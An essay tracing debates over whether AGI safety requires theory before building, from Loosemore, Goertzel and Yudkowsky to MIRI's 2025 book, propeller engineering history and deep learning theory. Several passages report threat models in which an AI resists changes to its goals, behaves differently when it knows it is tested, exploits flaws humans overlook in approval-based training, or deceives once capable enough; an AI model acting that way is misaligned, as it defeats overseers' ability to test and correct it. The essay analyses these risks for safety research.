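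Goertzel expected "careful and creative analysis" to produce designs that work despite the trickiness. People and automatic methods would then tune the settings by experiment. He thought Loosemore had less faith in working out a design and more in tools for tuning very flexible ones. Loosemore replied that they probably agreed about the importance of tuning and that their real disagreement was about the traps. Goertzel's summary was that Loosemore considered intelligence "even trickier than I do".

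Experiments can still address whether engineers can usually improve a system that works, but not well enough, through a series of small changes, or whether they get stuck. Researchers can vary a neural network's settings and measure the effect on the loss. Changes of architecture are harder to judge, because someone first has to decide which changes count as small. For example, Loosemore considered giving up stored truth values a complete redesign, but Ratcliff's practical system had already partly given them up.

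## Whether safety requires understanding before building

Loosemore and Goertzel disagreed about how hard it would be to find an AGI design that works. Yudkowsky was more worried that somebody would find one without understanding it. In a September 2005 message, which Loosemore quoted in full, Yudkowsky acknowledged that people build some technology without knowing what they are doing. But he wanted Friendly AI, his term for advanced AI that acts for the benefit of people, so he had renounced his "old ideas of blind exploration" and now intended to understand exactly what he was doing before he did it.

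Yudkowsky could therefore accept that trial and error might produce an AGI, and demand a theory for that reason. He needed an argument that trial and error could not also make the AGI safe.

### Three premises

Yudkowsky's institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made such an argument in 2015. Its researchers agreed that trial and error had produced many useful applications of AI. But they thought people would need unusually high confidence in the safety of a system more capable than its makers before trying it out in the world. They thought testing would be essential but not sufficient.

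They illustrated this with a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell ran an evolutionary search for an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One solution did not use the capacitors that a human designer would have relied on. It used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer, so it worked only while that computer was there. Simulated tests would not have revealed the problem, because the experimenters would have simulated only the features they thought mattered, which did not include radio reception.

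The argument rests on three premises. The first is that some errors cannot be undone. Nobody can fix a system that has killed everyone, and people may lose the chance to correct it even before that point. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) argues that a system pursuing a goal has a reason to stop people from changing the goal, since the change would make the original goal harder to achieve. The second premise is that the conditions in which a system is dangerous differ from those in which people can test it safely. The third is that a capable system may behave differently because it is being tested. MIRI compares such tests to judging whether a candidate would abuse power by giving them power in a board game, where they know that someone is watching.

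If tests resembled real use, engineers could still rely on trial and error when errors are irreversible, but they would need more tests. After 1,000 trials without a failure, testers can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%. If a failure would kill everyone, they may want a rate below one in a million, which requires an expensive run of about three million trials without a failure.

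A gap between testing and use is a more serious problem, because extra trials do not close it. Bird and Layzell could have run their circuit a million times in the same room and grown more confident in a design that would fail in the next room. Some current models already show awareness that they are being tested, which creates such a gap even when testers closely copy real conditions. But a gap matters much less if errors are reversible, because engineers can then discover it in use and repair the system. The case against trial and error therefore depends on errors being irreversible and on at least one of the other two premises.

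Trial and error can miss faults even when nobody sets out to fool the testers. John Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, describes a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages. The developers remove the messages, but the software still fails silently. Wentworth thinks that training an AI on human approval has the same effect, because it favours whatever faults people systematically overlook. He also imagines asking an AI to design a cheap fusion generator. The design works perfectly, but nobody thinks to ask whether it would be easy to turn into a bomb.

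Wentworth recommends that safety researchers focus on the cases where trial and error fails, since people will probably survive the others anyway. This is sensible advice about where to direct effort, but it includes no estimate of how likely those cases are.

### What a theory would add

The theory-first case also assumes that a theory could predict how a system will behave in conditions that tests can't reproduce. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who used to work at an engineering firm, gives a good example in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* His colleagues built a component for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. They could not test it there beforehand, but it worked the first time.

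Theory-first engineering involves a great deal of experiment. As Byrnes describes it, a team knows exactly what the device must do and in what conditions, and has models that predict the performance of the whole from the tolerances of its components. The team then tests the device under heat, vacuum, vibration and radiation, and compares detailed measurements with the models' predictions. A mismatch shows that the models have left something out. Passing a test shows only that the device works in the conditions of that test, but if a model has predicted the measurements in many conditions, the team has some reason to trust it in a new one.

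Byrnes thinks nothing less gives people a chance of getting a system right the first time in a very new situation, but he admits that nobody knows how to do it for AGI. Engineers can specify how much noise a sensor may produce, but not what an AGI should do each day while it runs a company, because the AGI's value would lie in having ideas that its owners had not had. Byrnes suspects that a specification would have to describe the system's motives instead. He doubts it would be enough to specify only what the system must not do, such as break the law, because a clever system would find loopholes in any list of prohibitions and nobody knows how to make it reliably respect their spirit.

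A common objection is that AI improves gradually, so each version serves as a test of the next. Byrnes replies that if you fear a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere, it does not help to try one a tenth as powerful and then double the power. He is right if the testers learn only that the atmosphere did not catch fire. But small explosions could also help physicists check a calculation of how heat spreads, and that calculation might apply to the large bomb too. Gradual progress is useful to the extent that something measurable in weak systems changes predictably as they become stronger.

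### Systems that nobody designed

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, renewed the argument in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they compare training an AI to growing a plant. A gardener can grow a plant by providing water, soil and sunlight, without knowing much about DNA. Engineers likewise run a procedure that adjusts billions of weights, but they know even less about how weights produce an AI's behaviour than biologists know about how genes produce an organism's.

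The book uses evolution to argue that such a procedure will not instil the motives its users want. Natural selection led people to seek out energy-rich food by giving them a taste for sugar. Their descendants invented sucralose, which is sweet but provides no energy. Developers similarly have to train on outward signs, such as whether people approve of an answer. A system that came to want the signs themselves would be helpful as long as helping was the best way to get them. With more power, it might drug people to make them express happiness.

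The analogy with evolution explains how the gap between tests and use could arise. Many different motives can produce the same behaviour in training and lead to different behaviour only when the system has new options. But the analogy shows only that such a mismatch is possible. Unlike evolution, developers look at their results and change what they are selecting for, and MIRI itself grants that deep learning is much less random than natural selection. A reviewer for Lawfare concluded that the book leaves three questions open: how hard it is to align an AI with human aims, whether a misaligned one could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

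*More Was Possible*, another review of the book, published in Asterisk, traces roughly its first two thirds to arguments that its authors' circle developed mostly between 2005 and 2008. The advice has changed more than the premises. In 2005, Yudkowsky planned to understand AI and then build it. Twenty years later, he and Soares want everyone to stop building it. MIRI still expects that people could in principle build AI without these defects, but regards this as a long-term hope. If safety requires a theory that will not arrive in time, that is a reason not to build AI.

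Looking for a theory also has risks. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares calls the prospects for alignment dim without a "science of artificial minds", but he expects such a science to make AI more powerful well before it makes AI safe.

### Was there ever a legible alternative?

The complaint that engineers grow AI systems suggests that they could have designed them instead. Byrnes questioned this in response to a 2022 remark by Yudkowsky about the billions of inscrutable numbers inside a language model. He asks whether the programmers of a designed AGI would have written facts such as "tires are usually black" into its code. If they did, they would also have needed to cover muddy tires, rare types of tire and everything else in the world, and the code would have become too long for anyone to understand. If they didn't, the code would have to define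 an algorithm that learns such facts for itself. That algorithm might be short and clear, but the one that produced GPT-3 was too, and the resulting model is still inscrutable.

This objection is strong against anyone who wants to understand everything that an AGI knows, but weaker against someone who wants to understand only what the system is trying to do and how it chooses its actions. On that view, the system's knowledge of tyres can be messy, provided that its goals are in a separate part that people can read.

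Goals have to refer to things in the world. MIRI's researchers illustrated this in 2015 with an imaginary computer the size of Jupiter whose only aim is to make as much diamond as possible. To choose a plan, it has to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world, and keep finding them after it learns that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. The researchers said that nobody knew how to write such a program, even with unlimited computing power. Human welfare is a far less precise goal than diamond, so people would need to understand at least the part of the system's learned knowledge that its goals refer to. In current language models, goals and knowledge are mixed together in the same weights.

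Byrnes therefore shows that some inscrutability was unavoidable, but not that all of it was. This matters because engineers might be able to restrict how a system learns so that its goals stay legible. Programmers similarly write software in a restricted style to make it easier to prove secure, because proving this about an arbitrary existing program is much harder.

### Loosemore on guarantees

Loosemore told Yudkowsky in 2005 that if working AGIs are complex in Loosemore's sense, "guarantees are impossible" and looking for them is a waste of time. He added that other indications of friendliness were "a different matter".

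His conclusion depends on the claim that nobody can derive even the few facts about an AGI's goals that matter for safety. This is stronger than the claim that nobody can derive its overall behaviour from its parts. The Game of Life shows the difference. A cell can turn on only if some of its neighbours are on, so even if nobody can derive all the game's patterns, it is easy to prove that none spreads faster than one cell per step. That is an absolute guarantee about a system he considered complex. But it follows directly from the local rule, and nobody has found a comparably short way to derive from a network's weights how it will treat people.

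Loosemore's point about other indications is harder to reconcile with the rest of his argument. Such indications would presumably come from watching a system behave, but he expected a Bayesian AGI to work at first and fail later. If complex systems can work well when small and fail as they grow, a small AGI's good behavior is weak evidence that a larger one will behave well. Yudkowsky could therefore use Loosemore's argument against theory as a reason to distrust tests.

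### Goertzel's answer to the "Scary Idea"

Goertzel wanted to get the theory from experiments, and he argued for this in a 2010 essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He had worked with the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI, which had helped fund OpenCog. Supporters of the Singularity Institute were now telling him they hoped OpenCog would fail, so that it would not kill everybody. He used "Scary Idea" to mean the belief that anyone who advances towards AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race.

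Goertzel had not found a clear argument for this belief, so he put one together from four claims:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could soon drift into having little respect for them.
- At some level of intelligence, an AGI is fairly likely to improve itself very rapidly, in what people call a hard takeoff, and nobody will be able to stop it.
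- A hard takeoff is highly likely to end badly unless it starts from a provably friendly design.

He found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible but not convincing. The claim matters only if building an AGI is something like picking a mind at random, which needs its own argument. He thought human values were robust, since they have kept changing and already take many forms. He considered a hard takeoff possible, but very unlikely before an AGI had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human. He expected progress to that level to be fairly gradual. He had no firm view on how a takeoff from an apparently friendly system would end.

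Goertzel complained that showing something to be possible is very different from showing it to be likely. This is a fair criticism of the phrase "highly likely", but a risk can justify caution without being highly likely. If someone gives a hard takeoff a 30% chance, and a fatal outcome a 50% chance given a hard takeoff, the combined risk is 15%, which is too low to support the Scary Idea but far too high to ignore.

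Goertzel also doubted that a proof of safety was feasible. A proof about an ideal computer applies to a real one only if our physics is right, and nobody knows how to turn "safety" into an exact mathematical goal. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that he thought might provably keep to its original goal, but it needed far too much computation to build. He strongly suspected that any highly intelligent system with realistic resources must be somewhat unpredictable. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) added that a proof would probably require dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics. They aimed instead to make friendly systems significantly more likely than unfriendly ones.

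Goertzel proposed building early AGIs such as artificial toddlers, robot butlers and scientists' helpers. Researchers would study these systems' thinking and ethical behavior, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity would then decide whether to build a superhuman AGI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to prevent dangerous developments. Like Yudkowsky, Goertzel wanted a theory before anyone built a superhuman AGI, but he expected researchers to need early AGIs to develop it.

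The plan depends mainly on Goertzel's belief in gradual progress. It works if researchers can study early systems safely and those systems are similar enough to later ones for the findings to still apply. It also requires that people can still stop once they have the theory. Goertzel lists a pause as one of the options, but near the end of the same essay he says that the race "is not going to voluntarily halt technological progress". If so, a theory showing that a pause was needed would come too late to be of much use.

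Goertzel and Pitt argued that starting development early would give ethical theory more time to keep up, because the same ideas would lead to slower progress now than in ten years, when computers and programming tools would be better. Their argument assumes that early work does not attract money and people that speed up progress.

### Trial and error with caution

Dan Hendrycks's textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), treats deep learning systems as complex systems and draws a more cautious lesson from this than Goertzel did. It argues that nobody can predict every way such a system might go wrong just by thinking about it, so some trial and error is unavoidable. It compares this to medicine, where researchers use their best theories to choose a drug but run clinical trials because they cannot work out all its interactions with the body.

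The textbook also warns that a safe system may become unsafe when developers scale it up. For example, a system might not attempt deception until it is capable enough to succeed. The textbook recommends making small systems safe and then scaling them up cautiously. It describes this as probably the best option, but says it does not guarantee safety.

The comparison with medicine works less well for the systems that worry Yudkowsky. A trial puts a limited number of volunteers at risk, their bodies are much like those of later patients, and the drug cannot detect that it is being tested. All three of his premises are weak in medicine. Clinical trials are good evidence that experiment can make up for an incomplete theory under those conditions, but they provide little evidence about what happens when the premises hold.

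The textbook also gives a reason to doubt that the lack of a theory is permanent. A system can seem complex because people have not yet found the right parts to describe. Superconductivity, the ability of some cold materials to carry current without resistance, once seemed to be a complex result of electrons interacting in metals. Physicists then explained it by treating pairs of electrons as the basic units.

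### Opposite policies from one premise

Even if Loosemore was right that complexity makes a theory of an AGI's behaviour impossible, people could still disagree about whether to build one. Those who think tests on weak systems are informative will conclude that builders should proceed by experiment, since there is no other source of knowledge. Others will conclude that nobody should build an AGI at all, because they think the test results will not carry over to stronger systems and the first serious error may leave no chance to correct it.

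| | Safe tests carry over to powerful systems | Safe tests do not carry over |
|---|---|---|
| A theory is within reach | Develop theory and systems together | Finish the theory before building |
| No theory is possible | Proceed by experiment | Do not build |

Goertzel belongs in the top left because he expected experiments to yield a theory. Yudkowsky was in the top right in 2005. He and Soares now give the advice in the bottom right, though they think a theory is far off rather than impossible. Loosemore is closest to the bottom left. He believed the map is relatively smooth near the human mind, which gave him some reason to expect small experiments there to be informative, but he did not show that they would keep a system safe.

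## The case that engineers can build on measurement without a theory

Aircraft designers in 1916 had a problem much like the one Loosemore described. They could not predict a propeller's performance from its shape, and trial and error in the air would have been dangerous. So they measured small propellers in a wind tunnel, and the results were good enough to design from. People who think AI can progress in the same way can still agree that a theory would be useful. Their case requires only that engineers can choose good settings from measured performance before anyone can explain it.

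### Forty-eight propellers

Walter Vincenti, a Stanford engineer, brought the propeller tests to historians' attention in his book *What Engineers Know and How They Know It*. He defined parameter variation as repeatedly measuring how a device performs while systematically changing its features or the conditions it works in. Hansen, in *Engineering Science and the Development of the NACA Low-Drag Engine Cowling*, traces the method to Greek military engineers, who varied the dimensions of full-size catapults. He says it appeals to people because they can use it to solve a complex problem without understanding every part of the problem.

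William Durand and Everett Lesley tested 125 propellers at Stanford between 1916 and 1926, according to Painter (2023), in *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection*. The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the forerunner of NASA, paid for the work with a $4,000 contract. Durand, in *Experimental Research on Air Propellers*, describes the first 48, which were wooden models three feet across. He varied five features:

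- the pitch, which is how far the propeller would advance in one turn if it moved through air like a screw through wood (0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 times the diameter)
- whether the pitch was the same all along the blade
- the width of the blade (narrow or wide)
- its outline (nearly straight or curved and tapering)
- its driving face (flat or hollowed)

Durand built 48 model propellers, one for each combination of three pitches and two versions of four other features. He and Lesley put each model in a steady wind, turned it at a range of speeds, and measured its thrust and the twisting force needed to turn it. *Experimental Research on Air Propellers, II* added more blade shapes, a model with adjustable pitch, and sets of propellers working in series. Aircraft engineers used the resulting catalogue for many years to match propellers to engines and airframes.

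### Why they did not calculate the answer

Rankine had published one version of propeller theory in 1865 and Froude another in 1878, when propellers drove only ships. Blake Corson, of the NACA's Langley laboratory, thought the early theory agreed remarkably well with experience, given its simple assumptions. But Rankine's version treats the propeller only as something that speeds up a stream of fluid, so it is little help in choosing between blade shapes.

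Froude's approach was more promising for designers. It divides the blade into short slices and treats each as a small wing. Durand and Lesley, in *Comparison of Model Propeller Tests with Airfoil Theory*, tried this on 80 of their models. They used wind-tunnel measurements of 48 small wings that matched the blade sections, and added up the forces along each blade. But a working propeller speeds up the air before it reaches the blades, which changes the angle at which the air meets them, and there was no generally accepted correction for this. Durand and Lesley left out all such corrections, hoping that the errors would follow a pattern simple enough to fix afterwards.

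The errors were less regular than that. Of 300 calculated values for power in the normal working range, 153 were too low and 147 too high, and the average error was 7.6%. The theory usually underestimated power for narrow blades and overestimated it for wide ones, but Durand and Lesley still judged the errors "too capriciously distributed" for anything beyond rough estimates and comparisons, so designers who needed more precise values had to use measurements.

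### From a model to an aeroplane

Measurements of small propellers are useful to a designer only if they also apply to large ones. Durand listed some fifteen quantities that might affect the result, from the diameter to the finish of the blade's surface. He reduced them by dimensional analysis, which relies on the fact that a law of physics cannot depend on whether people measure in feet or metres. For blades of a given shape, and leaving out a few effects he expected to be small, he obtained a formula equivalent to

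T = ρD²V² f(V/ND)

where T is the thrust, ρ the density of the air, D the diameter, V the forward speed and N the number of turns per second. The ratio V/ND has no units. It is the number of diameters that the propeller advances in one turn. The function f is different for each blade shape, and the engineer finds it by testing a model.

Suppose a nine-foot propeller will turn 30 times a second on an aeroplane flying at 100 miles an hour. A three-foot model in a 40-mile-an-hour wind has the same V/ND if it turns 36 times a second. The full-size propeller has 3 times the diameter and 2.5 times the forward speed, so in air of the same density its thrust should be about 56 times as large (3² × 2.5²). If the model pulls with 8 pounds, the full-size propeller should pull with 450.

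Testing a single blade shape at every combination of ten values each of density, diameter, forward speed and turning rate would take 10,000 measurements, but with the formula an engineer needs only ten, one for each of ten values of V/ND.

Durand insisted that only experience could justify the rule. He tested models of the same shape in four sizes, from 30 to 48 inches, and got nearly the same curve from each. In 1924 Lesley flight-tested five full-size propellers, and *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight* (Durand and Lesley, 1926) compared the results with model tests. The efficiencies were close, but thrust and power were both 6 to 10% higher in flight than the models predicted. These errors were about as large as the average error of the wing theory, but they all went in the same direction, so a designer could allow for them.

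The method therefore relied on some theory. Durand needed a list of the relevant quantities and a rule for applying results from small propellers to large ones, though he did not need to know how air flows around a blade. Language model engineers look for similar rules to transfer settings from small models to large ones, and they use scaling laws much as aircraft designers used Durand's curves.

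The method also depends on failures that do little damage. D. W. Taylor, the NACA's secretary, wrote that people could not risk many mistakes in a machine that endangers lives, so predicting performance from small-scale experiments was especially desirable. A bad model propeller wasted some pine and labour. Similarly, Hugging Face lost little when too high a learning rate ruined one of its small test runs. This partly answers Yudkowsky's objection to trial and error, because engineers can make many of their mistakes harmlessly. But small-scale testing works only for properties that the small version shares with the large one, and a tendency to deceive may not be one of them.

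### The "alchemy" dispute

In December 2017, researchers at NIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, argued about whether measurement was enough. Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht had won an award for a paper that had stood the test of time. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi said that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). He meant that researchers increasingly relied on tricks that worked well but that nobody properly understood.

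Some of his examples were cases where a trivial change had upset training. Within days, *An Addendum to Alchemy* (Rahimi and Recht, 2017) corrected one of them, which was an ordinary software bug. A change in how a program rounded numbers had turned one of the optimiser's settings from 0.999 into 1, which made the program divide by zero. In two other cases, changing the order in which the computer added numbers had led training to a very different solution. Rahimi and Recht had also shown a two-layer network on which gradient descent, the basic training method, did not settle at a minimum. A colleague thought they had picked an extreme problem, so they tried a far milder one and saw similar behaviour.

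The cases involving the order of addition are less alarming than they sound, because two different sets of weights can perform equally well. But they show that engineers may not get the same network when they repeat what looks like the same procedure.

Many people took the speech as a call for more theory. Rahimi and Recht replied that the most important part of rigour was "better empiricism, not more mathematical theories". They objected to experiments meant only to beat a benchmark, and asked for "simple experiments" and "simple theorems" that would explain what was going on. Rahimi and several colleagues made more specific proposals in 2018, which according to Live Science's *Google AI Expert* included deleting parts of an algorithm one at a time to see whether it still worked.

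Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, found the comparison with alchemy insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that working devices have almost always come before the theory that explains them. The telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. He thought this was because theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complex one only once it has practical importance. He also said that insisting on theory had already done harm, because researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, despite good results, when nobody could guarantee that training would converge. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you lost them elsewhere.

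The neglect of neural networks is LeCun's best evidence, and the success of language models has since strengthened it. His list of inventions is weaker evidence. Rankine and Froude published their propeller theories decades before the first aeroplane flew, and Alan Turing described a general-purpose computer in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic one. The list also includes only devices that worked. Alchemists developed useful techniques too, but no amount of experimenting would have let them turn lead into gold, and explaining why required a theory of the elements.

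Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a post on a computer science blog, similarly compares alchemy to cryptography before the mathematical work of Shannon and of Diffie and Hellman. Cryptography is a worrying precedent for anyone who relies on measurement. The makers of a cipher can check that they can't break it themselves, but that is little evidence that a cleverer enemy can't. Aircraft engineers, by contrast, can detect a bad propeller by measuring its thrust.

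Rahimi and Recht did not want to slow down invention, and they admired methods that worked without an explanation, so LeCun was partly answering a demand they had not made. LeCun agreed that better understanding was needed and told Rahimi to work on it. The two sides disagreed about whether the lack of understanding was a fault in the field or a normal stage in its development.

Tomaso Poggio took a middle view at an MIT panel, CBMM's *Is the theory of Deep Learning relevant to applications?* (2020). Alessandro Volta published his battery in 1800 without understanding electricity, and people built telegraphs, generators and electric motors without understanding it either. Maxwell's theory came about 60 years later, and Poggio said the real progress started then. Radio is his best example, because Maxwell's equations predicted waves that nobody had knowingly produced, and engineers could have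 improved telegraph wires for a long time without suspecting that such waves existed.

Poggio expected a theory to do the same for machine learning "very, very soon". Lorenzo Rosasco, on the same panel, was not sure that existing deep learning theory was useful to people who build systems. He recalled that about fifteen years earlier, theory had been precise enough to guide algorithm design, but researchers then moved to networks that were much harder to study.

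### Where measurement runs out

Parameter variation is reliable only within the range tested. In the earlier example, the tips of the nine-foot propeller move at about 850 feet a second, three quarters of the speed of sound, while the model's tips move at about 340. Air behaves differently near the speed of sound, so a test of the model can miss problems with the full-size propeller even when V/ND matches exactly. Durand knew about this gap because the speed of sound was on his list of relevant quantities, though he thought the resulting error was usually small. Engineers of neural networks have no comparably settled list, which makes it harder to know what a small model leaves out.

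Settings that interact cause a different problem. If Durand had started from a standard propeller and varied one feature at a time, he would have needed only seven models. But he could not have discovered, for example, that a wide blade helps at low pitch and hurts at high pitch. He could build every combination because he had only five features. With many more features, engineers can test a planned selection of combinations, but this works well only if most of the interactions are weak.

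The NACA ran into a strong interaction when it studied cowlings, the metal covers around aircraft engines. Fred Weick, who had learned the method from Durand and Lesley's work, tested ten designs, from a bare engine to a completely enclosed one. The enclosed engine overheated at first, as most people had expected, but it cooled well after his team changed the openings and added baffles to guide the air. The cowling raised one aeroplane's speed from 118 to 137 miles an hour. In early 1929, the NACA fitted the same type of cowling to the three engines of a Fokker. The cowling on the nose engine helped about as much as expected, but those on the two wing engines made no difference.

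Weick's team suspected that the position of the engine mattered, so they tested 21 positions around a wing. The best was in line with the wing, with the propeller well ahead of it, and nearly all American airliners and bombers used roughly this arrangement after 1932. This is good evidence against the claim that interactions defeat the method. The engineers had not foreseen the interaction, but they noticed it, measured it and designed around it. They could do so because the failure was obvious and harmless, and because they guessed correctly which feature to vary next.

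They were less successful from 1931 to 1934, when, as Hansen describes, more tests produced a "maze of contradictory data". Theodore Theodorsen, a physicist and engineer at the laboratory, had already warned that a science can develop by experiment alone "for only a certain time". He suspected that the blunt rear of the engine housing was distorting the drag measurements. His team kept testing many combinations of parts, but they also measured the air pressure inside and outside the cowling to calculate how the air flowed. They found that the early cowlings had cooled engines only by letting through far too much air, and that a good cowling could keep an engine cooler than no cowling at all.

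Theodorsen did the kind of experiment Rahimi and Recht wanted, one designed to find the cause of a result. Vincenti (2001), in *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design*, also says research engineers use theory and experiment together, partly to find out how useful a theory will be to designers.

Deep learning may have its own version of the Fokker problem. Rahimi and Recht pointed out that engineers adjust a network's architecture until the usual optimisers can train it. A new optimiser that reduces training error faster may then do worse on fresh data, because the architecture was chosen to suit the old one. If so, there could be a better pair of architecture and optimiser that an engineer would never find by changing only one of the two.

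### What each side would count as success

For Durand and Lesley, success meant that a designer could predict the thrust of an unbuilt propeller within a known margin. LeCun mainly wanted methods that worked better than their rivals, and he was willing to wait for the explanation. Rahimi and Recht wanted explanations that would satisfy a strict colleague and make other researchers more productive. They called "because it worked" a justification of last resort.

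Batch normalisation illustrates the difference. It rescales the numbers passing through a network to keep them in a steady range. Rahimi and Recht agreed that it "works amazingly well in practice", which makes it a success by LeCun's standard, but they still wanted to know why it works. Rahimi also thought the standard should depend on what people are building. He wrote that alchemy was fine for photo-sharing services, but that AI had become too important to society for such a casual approach. Explaining exactly why batch normalisation helps training would not be enough to meet Yudkowsky's standard, because researchers might still not know what the trained system will try to do.

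## Whether unpredictable details rule out a useful theory

Rahimi and LeCun disagreed about how badly deep learning needed a theory, but both thought it could have one. Loosemore thought that no theory could connect an intelligent system's parts to its behaviour, though he argued from experience of complex systems and had no proof. Several arguments more mathematical than his seem to support him, but each is about a particular kind of prediction that engineers may not need.

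### Processes with no shortcut

An astronomer can calculate where a planet will be in a thousand years without working out its position on each day before then. Wolfram's computationally irreducible processes, which Demski brought up in reply to Loosemore, have no such shortcut, so the fastest way to find the exact state after a million steps is to run all million. This limits only how quickly someone can get an exact answer, and an approximate one may come much sooner.

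In his 2024 essay *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Wolfram applied the idea to trained systems. He replaced the neural network with a grid in which each position follows one of two simple rules. To train it, he switched the rule at one random position at a time and kept every change that did not make the result worse. One task was to make a pattern that starts from a single cell survive for exactly 50 steps, which the method did easily. Different runs found different solutions, most of which looked random. Wolfram concluded that training picks out complicated behaviour that happens to do the job, rather than constructing a mechanism. He therefore does not expect a traditional "general science" of machine learning.

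Wolfram's experiments support a weaker conclusion. He expects the trained grids to be irreducible because they look so complicated, but he does not prove that they are. Simple solutions also exist, since a person can solve the 50-step task by using the second rule at one well-chosen position. Random changes normally miss this solution, but another training method might find it.

Wolfram also thinks that even an irreducible process always has some features that people can predict by a shortcut. The large-scale behaviour of a gas is one example, and the smooth training curves of large networks may be another. He is not sure that people can learn anything they want to know about a network from such features.

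### Questions that no program can always answer

Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953, states that no procedure can examine an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether its behavior has a given property, such as ever printing a certain password. The theorem applies to any property of behavior that some programs have and others lack.

The proof builds on Alan Turing's result that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Suppose someone had a checker that could always tell whether a program will print the password. Given any program P, they could write a program Q that runs P with its output hidden and then prints the password. Q prints the password exactly when P stops, so they could find out whether P stops by checking Q. This would contradict Turing's result, so no such checker can exist.

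Rice's theorem rules out a checker that handles every program, but engineers may still be able to prove something about a particular program. For a language model that reads a limited amount of text and does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token, the main obstacle to checking is the number of possible inputs, not undecidability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens, a tester could in principle try every input, but there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ of them, so nobody could finish. Rice's theorem is more relevant to a model that can write and run its own programs with no time limit.

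In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, Jonathan A. Simon (2024) grants that some questions about complex physical systems are undecidable, but adds that people may never have to settle those questions to get a good enough model.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Simon was replying to Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that AGI is impossible. In the reconstruction of their argument in Rapaport's *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts what the brain will do. But the brain is a complex system, and they hold that nobody can make such a model of a complex system.

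Landgrebe and Smith list seven features of complex systems. The elements change over time, and their interactions depend on which elements take part. Several physical forces act at once, energy comes in from outside, and the boundary with the environment keeps shifting. Small initial differences grow large, and averages can't be used to predict which path the system will take. The first two features resemble what Loosemore calls development and identity. But Loosemore expected people to build an AGI by experiment without a theory, whereas Landgrebe and Smith think people can't build one without a model.

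Rapaport, a computer scientist, replies that they show at most that present methods are limited. They write repeatedly that complex systems do not fit any "known" or "existing" kind of mathematics, which leaves open whether someone will invent a kind that fits. They also come close to defining a complex system as one that nobody can model, so they need separate evidence that the brain is one. He also thinks AI needs neither a copy of the brain nor perfect predictions. A self-driving car should have fewer serious accidents than human drivers, but nobody has to prove that it will have none. Language models support his claim about the brain, since their developers did not start from a model of it.

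Landgrebe and Smith's own definition of an adequate model weakens their case further. As Jonathan Simon quotes it, an approximate model is adequate if its errors do not matter for its intended purpose. A complex system can therefore have an adequate model for one purpose and none for another. In Simon's example, forecasters can rarely say more than a few hours ahead exactly which houses a hurricane will hit, but they can simulate how hurricanes typically behave. Similarly, an engineer might know how well a certain kind of network will perform without being able to predict any particular answer it gives.

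### Predicting the total without the parts

Physicists have long predicted totals in this way. According to *Prediction* (2010), the air in an office contains about 10²⁵ molecules, and after a few collisions nobody can predict where any one will go. Yet a short formula, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P to the volume V, the amount of gas n and the temperature T, where R is a constant. If each molecule is equally likely to be in either half of the room, the number in one half will typically differ from its average by about 1.6 trillion, which is less than one part in a trillion of that average.

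The deviations cancel because the molecules move almost independently. If they tended to follow each other, as traders do in a panic, the deviations would add up. So a system with many parts does not necessarily have a coarse theory. Somebody has to find a quantity for which the details cancel or do not matter.

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld searched for such quantities in systems even simpler than the Game of Life. Each system is a row of cells that are on or off, and a cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be in eight combinations, and a rule assigns on or off to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks, gave each block a single value, and looked for a new rule that acts on the blocks alone and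 always agrees with the original system. They found one for 240 of the 256 rules.

Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Suppose an observer groups its cells into blocks of three and counts a block as on only if all three cells are on. Three steps from now, a block will be on if and only if it and both neighbouring blocks are on now. The observer can therefore predict how quickly large solid patches shrink without tracking anything smaller.

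They also found a block rule for rule 110, which is computationally irreducible. One version predicts only that the sequence off-on-off-on-off never appears after the start. This prediction is exact and takes no time to work out, but is of almost no interest. An irreducible system can therefore have a coarse theory, though the theory may not predict anything people want to know.

### Learning mechanics

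Simon, Kunin and twelve colleagues (2026) think neural networks have many coarse quantities worth predicting. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, they offer five lines of evidence for a coming theory they call "learning mechanics", which would describe how training unfolds, predict averages and totals instead of single weights, and make numerical claims that experiments can refute.

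Researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly. If they remove every nonlinear step from a deep network, they can calculate that it learns the strongest relationships between inputs and outputs first. Ordinary networks also often learn simple patterns before complicated ones.

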